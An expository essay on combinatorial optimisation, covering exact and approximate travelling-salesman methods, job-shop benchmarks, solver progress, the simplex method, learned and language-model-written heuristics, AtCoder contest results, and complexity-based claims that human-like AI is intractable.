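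The solver gives each road a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the road and 0 means that it doesn't. The values of the roads that meet at each town must add up to 2, since a tour enters and leaves every town once. The solver minimises the total length, counting each road in proportion to its value. This easier problem, called the *linear relaxation*, is a *linear program*, which means that its rules and goal use only weighted sums of the variables. Computers solve such problems quickly. Every tour obeys the rules, so the minimum can't exceed the length of the shortest tour. In the example the minimum is 9, with every bridge at 1 and every side at ½.

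The solver now has a tour of 10 and a proof that no tour is shorter than 9. The difference is the *optimality gap*, here 1, or 11% of the bound. There are two ways to close it:

- A *cutting plane* is an extra rule that every tour obeys but the current fractional answer breaks. A round trip crosses between the triangles an even number of times, so it uses at most two of the three bridges. Given the rule about towns, the total length is always 12 minus the sum of the bridges' values. Limiting that sum to 2 raises the minimum to 10.
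- *Branching* splits the tours into two groups. The solver picks a side of a triangle and solves the linear program twice, once with that side fixed at 1 and once at 0. Both minimums are 10, so neither group contains a shorter tour.

*Branch and cut* combines branching with cutting planes. On large problems, the solver branches repeatedly and drops any group of tours whose lower bound is no shorter than the best tour found so far.

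Another kind of rule prevents separate loops by requiring the values of the roads leaving any set of stops to total at least 2. With 81,998 stops there are about 2^81,998 such rules, so the solver adds only those that its current answer breaks. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), this method can prove that a solution with 10¹⁰ variables satisfies more than 2^100,000 rules and is the best possible.

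Linear rules also let a solver reason by counting, which resolution can't do efficiently. In the pigeonhole formulas, adding the rules for the n + 1 pigeons shows that at least n + 1 variables are true, while adding the rules for the n holes shows that at most n are, a contradiction. Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) notes that cutting-plane reasoning therefore solves these formulas in polynomial time.

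### How large a tour can be

University of Waterloo traces the record for exact solutions from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 in 2006. The record instance came from chip design at Bell Laboratories and is still the largest solved. The largest with real road distances is the tour of Korean bars. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares it with earlier ones:

| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems after branching | Processor time |
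|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The Korean tour is the largest in the table but needed by far the fewest subproblems. The team had spent longer on cutting planes and compared 16 ways of splitting the tours at each branch. They can't rule out luck, because such a computation is too large to repeat many times.

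Proving that a tour is the shortest takes much more work than finding it. Within an hour, Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program LKH found a tour of the Korean bars that was 0.09% longer than the shortest, and he had the shortest one the next day. The proof that it was the shortest took until March, about three months after he started. For the 85,900-city instance, a heuristic had come within 0.1% of the optimum by 1991, fifteen years before the proof.

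For even larger instances, researchers accept a small gap between the best known tour and the lower bound. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, about 7.5 million kilometres long. Its lower bound dates from June 2007, and better tours brought the gap below 0.05% in 2008 and to 0.0471% in October 2025. The best tour has become only 192 kilometres shorter since November 2008, and the remaining gap is about 3,500 kilometres, so most of it probably comes from a weak lower bound. *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (University of Waterloo, 2020) reports a gap of 0.00074%. No instance this large has an exact solution, but size alone doesn't explain which instances remain open. A chip-design instance with 498,378 cities is also unsolved.

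### Guarantees before the search starts

An approximation guarantee holds for every instance in advance, but the best guarantees for tours are much weaker than the optimality gaps a solver can establish by working on a particular instance. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast method whose tour is at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest. It requires *metric* distances, which are the same in both directions and can't be shortened by going through a third city.

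The method starts with the shortest network that connects all the cities. This network is no longer than the best tour, because removing one link from the best tour leaves a network that also connects them all. The method then pairs up the cities that have an odd number of links and adds a link for each pair, keeping the total added length as short as possible. Skipping the other cities in the best tour gives a tour of the odd cities that is no longer. Taking every second link of this tour gives two pairings, and the shorter one is at most half as long as the best tour, so the added links are too. Every city now has an even number of links, so one round trip can use every link once. Skipping cities already visited doesn't make the trip longer, so the final tour is at most 1.5 times as long as the best one.

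Azizi Search's *Traveling Salesman Problem* reports that nobody improved on this guarantee for all metric distances until 2020, when it was improved by about 10⁻³⁶. Arora's method has a much stronger guarantee for cities on a plane, but record-setting programs don't use it.

Without the metric condition, no fast method can guarantee a tour within a constant factor of the shortest unless P equals NP. Suppose a fast method always came within a factor of 100. Given any network with n dots, we can set the length of each line to 1 and the length of each missing connection to 100n + 1. If the network has a Hamilton circuit, the shortest tour has length n, so the method must return a tour no longer than 100n. That tour can't use a missing connection, so it is a Hamilton circuit. The method would therefore decide whether any network has a Hamilton circuit, which is an NP-complete problem. The same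 argument works for any other constant factor.

### Job shops

A simple lower bound on the length of a schedule is the total work assigned to the busiest machine. In a 1984 instance with ten jobs and five machines, one machine has tasks of 95, 16, 98, 79, 37, 79, 77, 83, 25 and 77 time units. They add up to 666, and a schedule of that length exists, so it is optimal. For most instances, this bound is not enough to prove that a schedule is optimal.

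The most famous job-shop scheduling instance has only ten jobs and ten machines. It appeared in 1963, and Jacques Carlier and Éric Pinson were the first to solve it, 26 years later, in *An Algorithm for Solving the Job-Shop Problem*. They used branch and bound with lower bounds computed from one machine at a time, and they fixed the order of two tasks whenever the other order could not lead to a better schedule. Current solvers solve it in less than a minute.

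ScheduleOpt's *JSPLib* tracks 332 standard instances and lists 100 of them as open. The examples below show how little size says about difficulty:

| Jobs × machines | Lower bound | Best schedule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 (from 1963) | 930 | 930 | none |
| 1,000 × 10 | 515,334 | 515,334 | none |
| 50 × 15 (dmu31) | 5,640 | 5,640 | none |
| 50 × 15 (dmu71) | 6,129 | 6,207 | 1.3% |
| 20 × 15 (swv07) | 1,541 | 1,594 | 3.4% |
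| 20 × 20 (dmu46) | 3,780 | 4,035 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 549,392 | 877,062 | 60% |

Solvers finish the 1,000 × 10 instance in under a minute. With so many jobs, one is nearly always ready for the busiest machine, so the simple lower bound is probably easy to reach. When the numbers of jobs and machines are similar, jobs and machines have to wait for each other, and the simple bounds are weaker. The order in which jobs visit the machines also matters. The two 50 × 15 instances come from the same collection, but in dmu71 every job must pass through one half of the machines before it reaches the other half. Of the 40 instances in the collection with this restriction, 39 are open, compared with six of the other 40.

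A gap of 60% means that the best schedule found could be anywhere from optimal to far too long. Most of these instances are also artificial. Taillard's 80 instances, twelve of which are open, came from a random number generator described in *Benchmarks for basic scheduling problems*. Instances from real factories may be easier, or extra conditions may make them harder.

### Faster machines and better algorithms

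Many practical problems fit the form of a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these programs have improved enormously, partly because computers are faster and partly because the algorithms are better. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the two separately and quote an earlier comparison by Robert Bixby, a founder of two leading solver companies. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives an estimate for mixed-integer programs that leaves out hardware:

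| Period | Type of program | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2001 (Bixby) | linear | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | linear | about 20 | about 9 |
| 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | mixed-integer | about 20 | about 50 |
| 1991–2015 | mixed-integer | not counted | 780,000 |

Koch and colleagues warn that the factors vary greatly between instances. They also think their averages understate the progress, because the old programs couldn't solve many instances that now take seconds. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the chief executive of the solver company Gurobi designed and analysed one such benchmark, and so had a reason to show large gains. It adds that the time limit probably made the early solvers look better than they were.

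A 780,000-fold speed-up would let a program that tries every setting of its yes-or-no variables handle only about 20 more variables. Solvers gained much more because cutting planes and other techniques removed most of the search. Their bounds are often strong on industrial problems, but weak bounds are a large part of why the square job shops remain open.

The largest savings from such solvers have come in industries that run the same schedule repeatedly. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which manages a large part of the US power grid, uses mixed-integer programming to decide when each power plant should run. It estimated that its region saved between 2.1 and 3.0 billion dollars from 2007 to 2010, though that figure also includes the benefits of coordinating many utilities in one market.

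Linear relaxations work poorly for job shops, and ScheduleOpt dropped a leading mixed-integer solver from its tests for this reason. *Constraint solvers* do better. They track the earliest and latest times each task can start, tighten these limits with rules about the machines, and often learn clauses from conflicts, as CDCL does. Google's open-source CP-SAT, one of the best known, also uses linear relaxations. According to MiniZinc (2026), it won gold in four of the five categories of that year's challenge for constraint solvers, and a version based on local search took silver in the fifth. The organisers also ran the commercial solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and CP Optimizer, but the rules excluded those from the prizes.

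CP-SAT's results depend heavily on the number of cores it runs on. In the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, whose problems have yes-or-no variables and linear rules, it came 35th in the main optimisation ranking on one core, solving 230 of 585 instances. On 16 cores it solved 374, compared with 369 for the single-core winner, although the organisers caution that the comparison isn't exact. All the solvers together finished 76% of the instances. This is a weaker result than the records for tours, partly because the organisers limited the number of easy instances.

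### The simplex method

Branch and cut may solve thousands of linear programs for one tour, usually with the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The first problem solved with this method had 9 constraints and 77 variables and took 120 man-days by hand (Bixby, 2015, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*). The constraints of a linear program mark out a region with flat sides, and if there is a best point, at least one corner is a best point. The method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the value of the goal until no neighbouring corner is better.

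In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found linear programs on which the simplex method takes exponentially many moves. With two variables, the region is given by 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x/4 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/4, and the goal is to make y as large as possible. One move from the corner (0, 0) to (0, 1) would reach the best point, but a version of the method that changes x whenever doing so increases y goes from (0, 0) to (1, ¼), then (1, ¾), then (0, 1), visiting every corner. Extended to d variables, the region has 2ᵈ corners and the method visits all of them, which for 50 variables is about 10¹⁵. Researchers have since found similar examples for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner. In practice, however, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

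Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programming itself is in P, using the *ellipsoid method*, which always finishes in polynomial time. But *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reports that no version of this method has performed satisfactorily in practice, and that researchers got their best results by replacing it with a form of the simplex method, which lacks the guarantee but was faster.

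Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation in 2001 with *smoothed analysis*, in which an adversary chooses the worst possible linear program and then small random noise is added to every number in it. They proved that a simplex method then needs only polynomially many moves on average, so the bad examples depend on very precise numbers. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) gives the original bound as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, where σ is the size of the noise, d the number of variables and n the number of constraints. For 100 variables and 200 constraints, that is more than 10³⁰⁰, while the region can't have more than about 10⁵⁹ corners. The bound shows that growth is polynomial, but it is too large to help predict the number of moves for a problem of this size.

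Later researchers lowered the bound in steps. Bach and Huiberts reached σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·log(n)^(7/4), or about 60 million moves for the same problem with σ = 0.01, ignoring constants and smaller terms. They also proved that no simplex method can have a much better dependence on σ. The bound is still far above the few hundred moves expected in practice.

It is unclear whether noise explains the method's speed. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical linear programs are non-zero, while the noise in smoothed analysis makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, the Klee–Minty examples still take exponentially many moves under at least one standard rule. The theory also gives better bounds when there is more noise, whereas solver manuals advise users to enter their data as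 precisely as possible. In one real problem, random changes of 0.1% to some of the numbers made the original solution break a constraint by 150% on average.

Bach and colleagues therefore modelled the software as well as the data. They read textbooks, manuals and source code, interviewed solver developers, and found that all good implementations scale the input, slightly shift the limits and let a solution break constraints by a tiny amount. With assumptions based on these features, they proved that a simplex method takes polynomial time on average. Developers had added the features because they worked, decades before anyone could prove such a guarantee.

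## Learned heuristics against classical solvers

Keld Helsgaun's LKH, the program that found the shortest tour of the Korean bars, is a heuristic that he has refined by hand for decades. Researchers have tried to have computers learn such heuristics instead. Some train a neural network to output a solution directly, and others have a language model write the heuristic's code and keep the versions that score best.

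Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, imagine a scientist who wants a short route around the posters at a conference. The posters will probably be arranged fairly regularly, so she wonders whether a program could learn a method for such layouts. The main weakness of learned heuristics is that they can perform worse on instances unlike those they were trained on.

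### Networks that output a tour

Older sequence networks chose each output from a list of fixed length, so a network trained on tours of ten cities couldn't handle eleven. In *Pointer Networks* (2015), Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly solved this by having the network give each input city a probability of coming next. They trained it on a million maps of random points with example tours. On maps of 20 cities, its tours averaged 3.88 units, compared with 3.83 for the shortest possible tours. The network sometimes repeated a city or left one out, so a search procedure had to restrict it to valid tours.

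Good example tours take a lot of computation to find for larger maps. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Bello, Pham and colleagues trained a network without them by rewarding it for short tours. Kool and colleagues used the same idea with a network based on attention. For example, if four towns are at the corners of a rectangle, at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 3), the tour around the edge has length 14 and the other two possible tours have lengths 16 and 18, so the network gets the highest reward for the tour around the edge.

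1. The network turns each town's coordinates into a list of 128 numbers and updates the lists with attention, so that each one also reflects where the other towns are.
2. It picks a starting town, say town 3.
3. It scores the unvisited towns, taking into account the map as a whole, the current town and the starting town. Suppose the scores are 2 for town 1, 0 for town 2 and 1 for town 4. The probabilities are proportional to e raised to each score, so they are 67%, 9% and 24%.
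4. It moves to town 1 and scores the two remaining towns, say with probabilities of 82% for town 2 and 18% for town 4.
5. It moves to town 2, and then only town 4 is left. The tour is 3, 1, 2, 4, with length 14.

During training, the program draws each choice at random according to these probabilities. It compares the new tour with the one that the best earlier version of the network produces by always picking the most likely town. If the earlier version's tour has length 16, training makes every choice in the new tour more likely if that tour has length 14 and less likely if it has length 18. Kool and colleagues repeated this on 128 million random maps and compare it to how Go programs improve by playing against themselves.

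The trained network's tours were 0.3% longer than the shortest on average for 20 cities, 1.8% for 50 and 4.5% for 100. When it drew 1,280 tours for each map and kept the best, the gap for 100 cities fell to 2.3%. That took an hour for 10,000 maps, while Concorde, a specialised exact solver, found the shortest tours for all of them in three minutes. Kool and colleagues wanted one design that could learn many problems, rather than one that could beat Concorde. With the same settings, their design also learned good heuristics for five other routing problems.

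Diffusion models choose all the links of a tour together instead of adding one city at a time. *DIFUSCO* (2023) describes a solver that starts from random guesses about which pairs of cities the tour links, then removes the noise in steps, as AlphaFold 3 does with atom positions. A separate procedure assembles the most likely links into a valid tour and improves it with small changes. The solver was trained on tours from Concorde for up to 100 cities and from a version of LKH for up to 10,000. On seven standard maps with 51 to 150 cities, DIFUSCO's tours were between 0.03% and 2% longer than the shortest, according to *An Efficient Diffusion-based Non-Autoregressive Solver for Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025).

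### Simple methods that did as well

A learned solver can look impressive because its developers compared it with a weak method. An *independent set* is a set of dots in a network, no two of which are joined by a line, and finding the largest one is NP-hard. In 2022 Martin Schuetz and his colleagues at Amazon reported that a graph neural network matched or outperformed existing solvers on this problem, for networks of up to a million dots. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) reported in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* that a much simpler method did better. It adds the dot with the fewest lines to the set, deletes that dot and its neighbours from the network, and repeats until no dots are left.

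On random networks with five lines per dot, this greedy algorithm found sets 6% larger than the neural network did. With a million dots, the greedy algorithm, running on a laptop, was more than 10,000 times faster. Schuetz's team had compared their neural network only with an algorithm whose running time grows almost as the cube of the number of dots, and only on networks of at most 500 dots. Other standard methods, such as simulated annealing, come within about 0.6% of the estimated maximum. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi concluded that these instances are easy, and suggested testing on random networks with more than 16 lines per dot. In those networks, the large independent sets split into separate clusters, as the solutions of random formulas do.

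In their *Reply to* this comment, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) argue that random networks with so few lines favour greedy algorithms and lack the highly connected hubs of real networks. They also changed one type of layer in their neural network and raised the penalty for choosing two joined dots. The improved method matched the greedy algorithm at three lines per dot, and a small gap remained at five. With a simpler final check, its running time grew as n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy algorithm. They add that their neural networks have shown the potential to beat greedy algorithms on dense colouring problems. The reply makes a fair case that the method can be improved and applied more widely, but on independent sets the method at best matches one of the simplest algorithms available. The reply also compares how fast the running times grow without claiming that the neural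 network was faster at any size tested.

A learned solver may also owe its results to the conventional code around its neural network. In 2018 Zhuwen Li, Qifeng Chen and Vladlen Koltun published a widely cited search program for independent sets. Its neural network estimates how likely each dot is to belong to the largest set, and the search tries the most likely dots first. The program also borrows routines from KaMIS, a conventional solver, to simplify the network of dots and improve finished solutions. For *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (2022), Böther, Kißig and colleagues ran the published code and wrote their own version.

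Böther and colleagues ran one test on 500 satisfiability formulas converted into graphs of about 1,200 to 1,350 vertices. Without the borrowed routines, the published program found no solution to any of them within 30 seconds. With the routines, the rewritten program found sets averaging 426.25 vertices. When they replaced the neural network's estimates with random numbers, the average was 426.48, so the trained network contributed nothing measurable on these instances.

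They found one exception, a solver called Learning What to Defer, which uses reinforcement learning. On a standard set of graphs, it took four seconds on average where KaMIS took 121, and its results were nearly optimal. Its solutions became noticeably worse when random numbers replaced its neural network, so the network had learned something useful.

### Larger and less regular instances

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, compared 16 learned solvers with the best conventional ones on eight problems. They took most test instances from competitions and public collections, and gave each solver one hour per instance on one processor core, plus a graphics processor for the neural networks. They measured the gap from the best known solution, not from a proven bound, and counted a failure to find any valid solution as a gap of 100%. The table gives average gaps for six of the problems,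 on the harder of each problem's two sets of instances.

| Problem | Size | Conventional solver | Best neural network | Best program written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 10,000 to 10 million cities | 2.9% | 21% | 32% |
| Vehicle routing | 3,000 to 30,000 cities | 6.7% | 11% | 6.5% |
| Independent set | 1,150 to 4,000 dots | 2.7% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Steiner tree | 64 to 4,096 dots | 0.5% | 13% | 5.8% |
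| Facility location | 2,000 sites, 2,000 customers | 0.01% | 55% | 7.4% |
| Job shop with a choice of machines | up to 100 jobs, 60 machines | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

In vehicle routing, several vehicles of limited capacity share the deliveries. A Steiner tree is the minimum-weight network that connects a given set of points and may pass through others. The last two columns make the learned methods look better than they are, because they show the best of several results, chosen once the results were known.

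The neural solver LEHD had a published gap of 0.72% on a standard set of tours, but in Feng and colleagues' tests its gap was 10% on the easier tours and 77% on the harder ones. Developers usually train a network on random maps of one size and test it on maps of the same kind and size. Performance can drop on other maps, as it did with the 2015 pointer network. After training on 5 to 20 cities, it did well on 25, but its 50-city tours were 32% longer than those from Christofides' method. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the problem is too complex for the network to have learned a procedure that works at every size.

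Large instances also use up the solver's time and memory. LEHD runs its network once for each city, and it couldn't finish a tour of ten million cities within the hour. Networks ran out of memory on four of the eight problems. LKH is also fast when its user asks for a quick answer, which undercuts the networks' supposed advantage in speed. On a map of 18,512 cities, LKH found a tour with a gap of 1.2% in 5 seconds. SIL, the best neural solver on this map, took 41 seconds and had a gap of 5.6%, while DIFUSCO took 266 seconds and had a gap of 31%.

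Most of these neural networks pass information between neighbouring points, which suits a map, where a good tour mostly links cities that are close together. Feng and colleagues trained one network to predict the extra points in Steiner trees on flat maps and another to predict them on graphs with no such geometry. The first learned quickly and the second made no progress, so size is only part of the difficulty. On travelling salesman problems with 323 to 932 stops, where the distance from A to B can differ from the distance back, a recent neural solver had a gap of 15%, compared with 0.08% for LKH.

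The networks improve on weak heuristics. On the easier maps, the standard 2-opt method, which repeatedly replaces two links of a tour, had a gap of 20%, while DIFUSCO, which runs 2-opt after its network, had a gap of 4.2%. But LKH had a gap of 0.03%, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether a network could improve a heuristic that is already strong.

### Language models that write the heuristic

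Feng and colleagues also tested systems in which a language model writes an ordinary program. The best known are Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). One of FunSearch's tasks was *online bin packing*, in which a rule must put each item into a bin before the next arrives. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. If the bins hold 10 units and items of 5, 7, 2, 3 and 3 arrive in that order, best fit puts the 5 and the 7 in separate bins and the 2 with the 7. This leaves a space of 1 that no item can use, so best fit needs three bins. A rule that avoids tiny leftover spaces would put the 2 with the 5 and need only two.

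FunSearch looks for better rules by repeating four steps:

1. It keeps a store of programs with their scores, starting with a simple one such as best fit.
2. It shows a language model some of the better programs and asks for an improved version.
3. It runs the new program on a set of test instances and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or breaks a rule.
4. It adds the surviving program to the store with its score, so good programs appear in later requests.

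FunSearch keeps several groups of programs so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Periodically, it replaces the worst groups with copies of good programs from the others. The rule it found for bin packing puts an item in a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise prefers to leave more room. This rule used fewer bins than best fit on the test instances.

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger models. It can change programs hundreds of lines long, while FunSearch changed one short function. It also needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. DeepMind reported that a rule AlphaEvolve wrote for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the record since 1969. The systems that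 rewrite SAT solvers work in a similar way.

The language model doesn't have to be right often, because the test in step 3 filters out its bad proposals. Because the loop relies on this test, it suits only problems where a computer can score a proposal with little computation, and a program may do well on the test instances and badly elsewhere.

Feng and colleagues ran FunSearch and two similar systems for 64 rounds on each problem, with mixed results. On ten hard vehicle-routing instances, the gap for FunSearch's program was only 0.2 percentage points smaller than the gap for HGS, the best conventional heuristic they tested. On the easier independent-set instances, a system that repeatedly revises its best program so far had a gap of 1.3%, compared with 1.5% for KaMIS. But the same systems had gaps of 32% to 38% on the large tours. Their programs mostly combined known techniques such as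 simulated annealing.

The researchers suspect that language models have learned many algorithms but can't predict which will work well, so quality may vary from run to run. The scoring could also be to blame, because the systems tested their travelling-salesman programs on maps of 1,000 cities, for at most five minutes each, while the final instances had up to ten million cities. The tests used only 64 rounds and the models of 2025, so they are better evidence of what the method achieves with little computation than of the best it can achieve.

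### The AtCoder heuristic contests

AtCoder is a Japanese company that runs programming contests. In its heuristic contests, everyone gets the same new optimisation problem, usually one with no known efficient solution. Contestants write a program that finds the best answer it can within a short time limit, and the quality of the answers decides the ranking.

At the 2025 World Tour Finals, contestants had to steer robots across a grid to their targets with as few commands as possible. They could add walls and move whole groups of robots with one command. An OpenAI model worked on the problem for ten hours without human help, under the same conditions as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It led for most of the contest but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho.

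In December 2025, ALE-Agent, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 human contestants. The problem simulated production on several levels, and contestants had four hours. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, reports that ALE-Agent used a method the problem's designers hadn't expected, assigning value to production equipment not yet in use. This helped it avoid plans that looked good early on but led to a dead end. Sakana spent about $1,300, mostly on calls to models from OpenAI and Google.

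OpenAI's system won the heuristic division of the 2026 finals, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour humans. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Psyho as saying that it "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that the humans would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate. The next day the system also won the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions.

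These results are good evidence that AI systems can now write better heuristics for an unfamiliar problem than the best human programmers can in the same time. The loss in 2025 and the clear win in 2026 also suggest rapid progress, although the two problems were different. The contests rank contestants against one another rather than against a proven bound, so they don't show how close the winning programs came to the best possible answers. They also don't show that an AI system could write a better tour-finding program than LKH, which experts have refined for decades, because contestants don't compete against programs like that.

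AtCoder also tells contestants how it generates the test instances, so they can write programs for the kind of instance those programs will face. A delivery firm or factory whose orders change from month to month can't rely on this. But the contests resemble a common practical situation, in which a company has an unusual scheduling problem with no specialised solver, and someone has to write a decent heuristic within a few days.

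## Training neural networks, and claims that human-level AI is intractable

AlphaFold, KataGo and the language models that write heuristics all depend on training, adjusting a neural network's weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Fitting even a tiny network exactly is NP-complete, yet companies routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. Some researchers have nevertheless used complexity theory to argue that nobody can train a human-like AI in any realistic time, or that language models can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity.

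### A network with three nodes

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with n inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds give the right output for every example in a list.

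Their proof starts from a colouring problem. Given some items and some groups of items, the task is to colour each item red or blue so that no group has only one colour. This is NP-complete when groups can have three items. Two groups of two are enough to show how the proof works. For items 1, 2 and 3, with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the training examples are:

| Input | Required output | Meaning |
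|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | no items |
| 100, 010, 001 | 0 | each item alone |
| 110, 011 | 1 | the two groups |

A few extra examples force the output node to give 1 only when both hidden nodes do. Each item alone must then switch off at least one hidden node. Items that switch off the first node are coloured red, and the rest blue. If items 1 and 2 were both red, each would push the first node's sum from above its threshold down to the threshold or below. Together they would push it lower still, so the input 110 would give 0 instead of 1. Every group must therefore contain both colours. Conversely, any valid colouring, such as item 2 red and the others blue, gives weights that fit all the examples.

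### Why gradient descent works anyway

*Gradient descent* measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the error fastest, makes that change and repeats. On a network with few weights, it can get stuck at a poor fit.

Surplus weights make fitting much easier. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and a hidden layer of more than 1,000 nodes with random, fixed weights. Training then only has to find output weights that satisfy 1,000 linear equations with more than 1,000 unknowns. Elimination solves such a system quickly, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Theorists have proved that gradient descent also reaches a perfect fit when it adjusts all the weights, if the layers are wide enough, but the proofs need much wider layers than engineers use. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 training images random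 labels, and standard networks still learned every label.

Those networks couldn't predict the labels of new images, because there was no pattern to learn. Natural data have patterns, and a network can learn them in stages. Detecting edges helps a little in telling cats from lorries, and detecting shapes helps more, so the error can fall gradually. Engineers also don't need the exact optimum, so they stop when the network predicts well on examples it hasn't seen. A language model can't reach zero error anyway, since most sentences can continue in several ways.

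### Parity functions

A parity function has no such stages. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of n bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the chosen positions contain a 1. Suppose the secret positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the learner guesses 1 and 2. Its predictions are right only when position 3 contains a 0, which is half the time, so a nearly correct answer predicts no better than a coin toss.

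In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah studied neural networks learning parity, where the task is to predict whether the bits at certain secret positions in an n-bit input include an odd number of 1s. They showed that the gradient is almost the same whichever positions are secret, and that the differences shrink exponentially as n grows. In their experiments, a network made no progress at about 30 bits. Extra weights don't solve this problem, because a large network can memorise the training examples and still fail on new ones.

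This problem is hard for gradient descent, but Gaussian elimination can solve it because each example is a linear equation modulo 2. Elimination finds the secret positions from slightly more than n examples. If some labels are wrong at random, elimination fails too, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Lattice-based cryptography relies on a close relative of this noisy problem.

The form of the data also matters. The problem becomes easy if each example shows the running total (odd or even) after every position, because the learner then only has to identify which 1s change the total.

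### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious attempt to turn such hardness into a limit on AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, trying to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw error-free examples that pair a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a human might do in it. Any learning method is allowed, including ones not yet invented, and a program that meets the goal is certain to exist.

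The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program within a given size limit that behaves in a human-like way more often than chance. Chance is the share of all possible behaviours that a human might show in the situation. The program has to beat chance by a margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and the learning method's probability of success must also shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose every situation calls for a yes or no and only one answer is human-like. If n is 1,000 and the margin and probability are both set at 1/n, a method qualifies if one attempt in a thousand produces a program that gives the human-like answer 50.1% of the time.

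The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of bit strings with yes-or-no labels, and the task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program within the size limit predicts every label, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this problem is intractable under the usual assumptions.

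If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, one could run it many times on examples from this source, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. With the margins above, 10,000 runs would almost certainly include a success, and about 30 million fresh examples per program would be enough to tell 50.1% accuracy from 50%. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, a perfect program almost certainly wouldn't exist. This takes polynomial time, so a fast learning method would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable.

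Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems decoys and say they seem human-like because testing is lax. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that nobody can quickly assemble a mind from separately built parts, since that would be a fast way to build the whole.

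### What the proof assumes about the data

The proof needs a learning method that works on any data Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, even data unrelated to people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that the informal version of AI-by-Learning concerns examples of human behaviour, while the proof covers every source of examples that a computer can sample in polynomial time. A method could learn well from human behaviour and fail on other sources that the proof covers. The proof shows only that no fast method learns from all such sources, and theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

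Guerzhoy points out that the argument for intractability also applies to tasks that neural networks can learn. The proof still goes through if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, yet neural networks have classified those photographs well since 2012. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn to tell whether an image is brighter than average grey.

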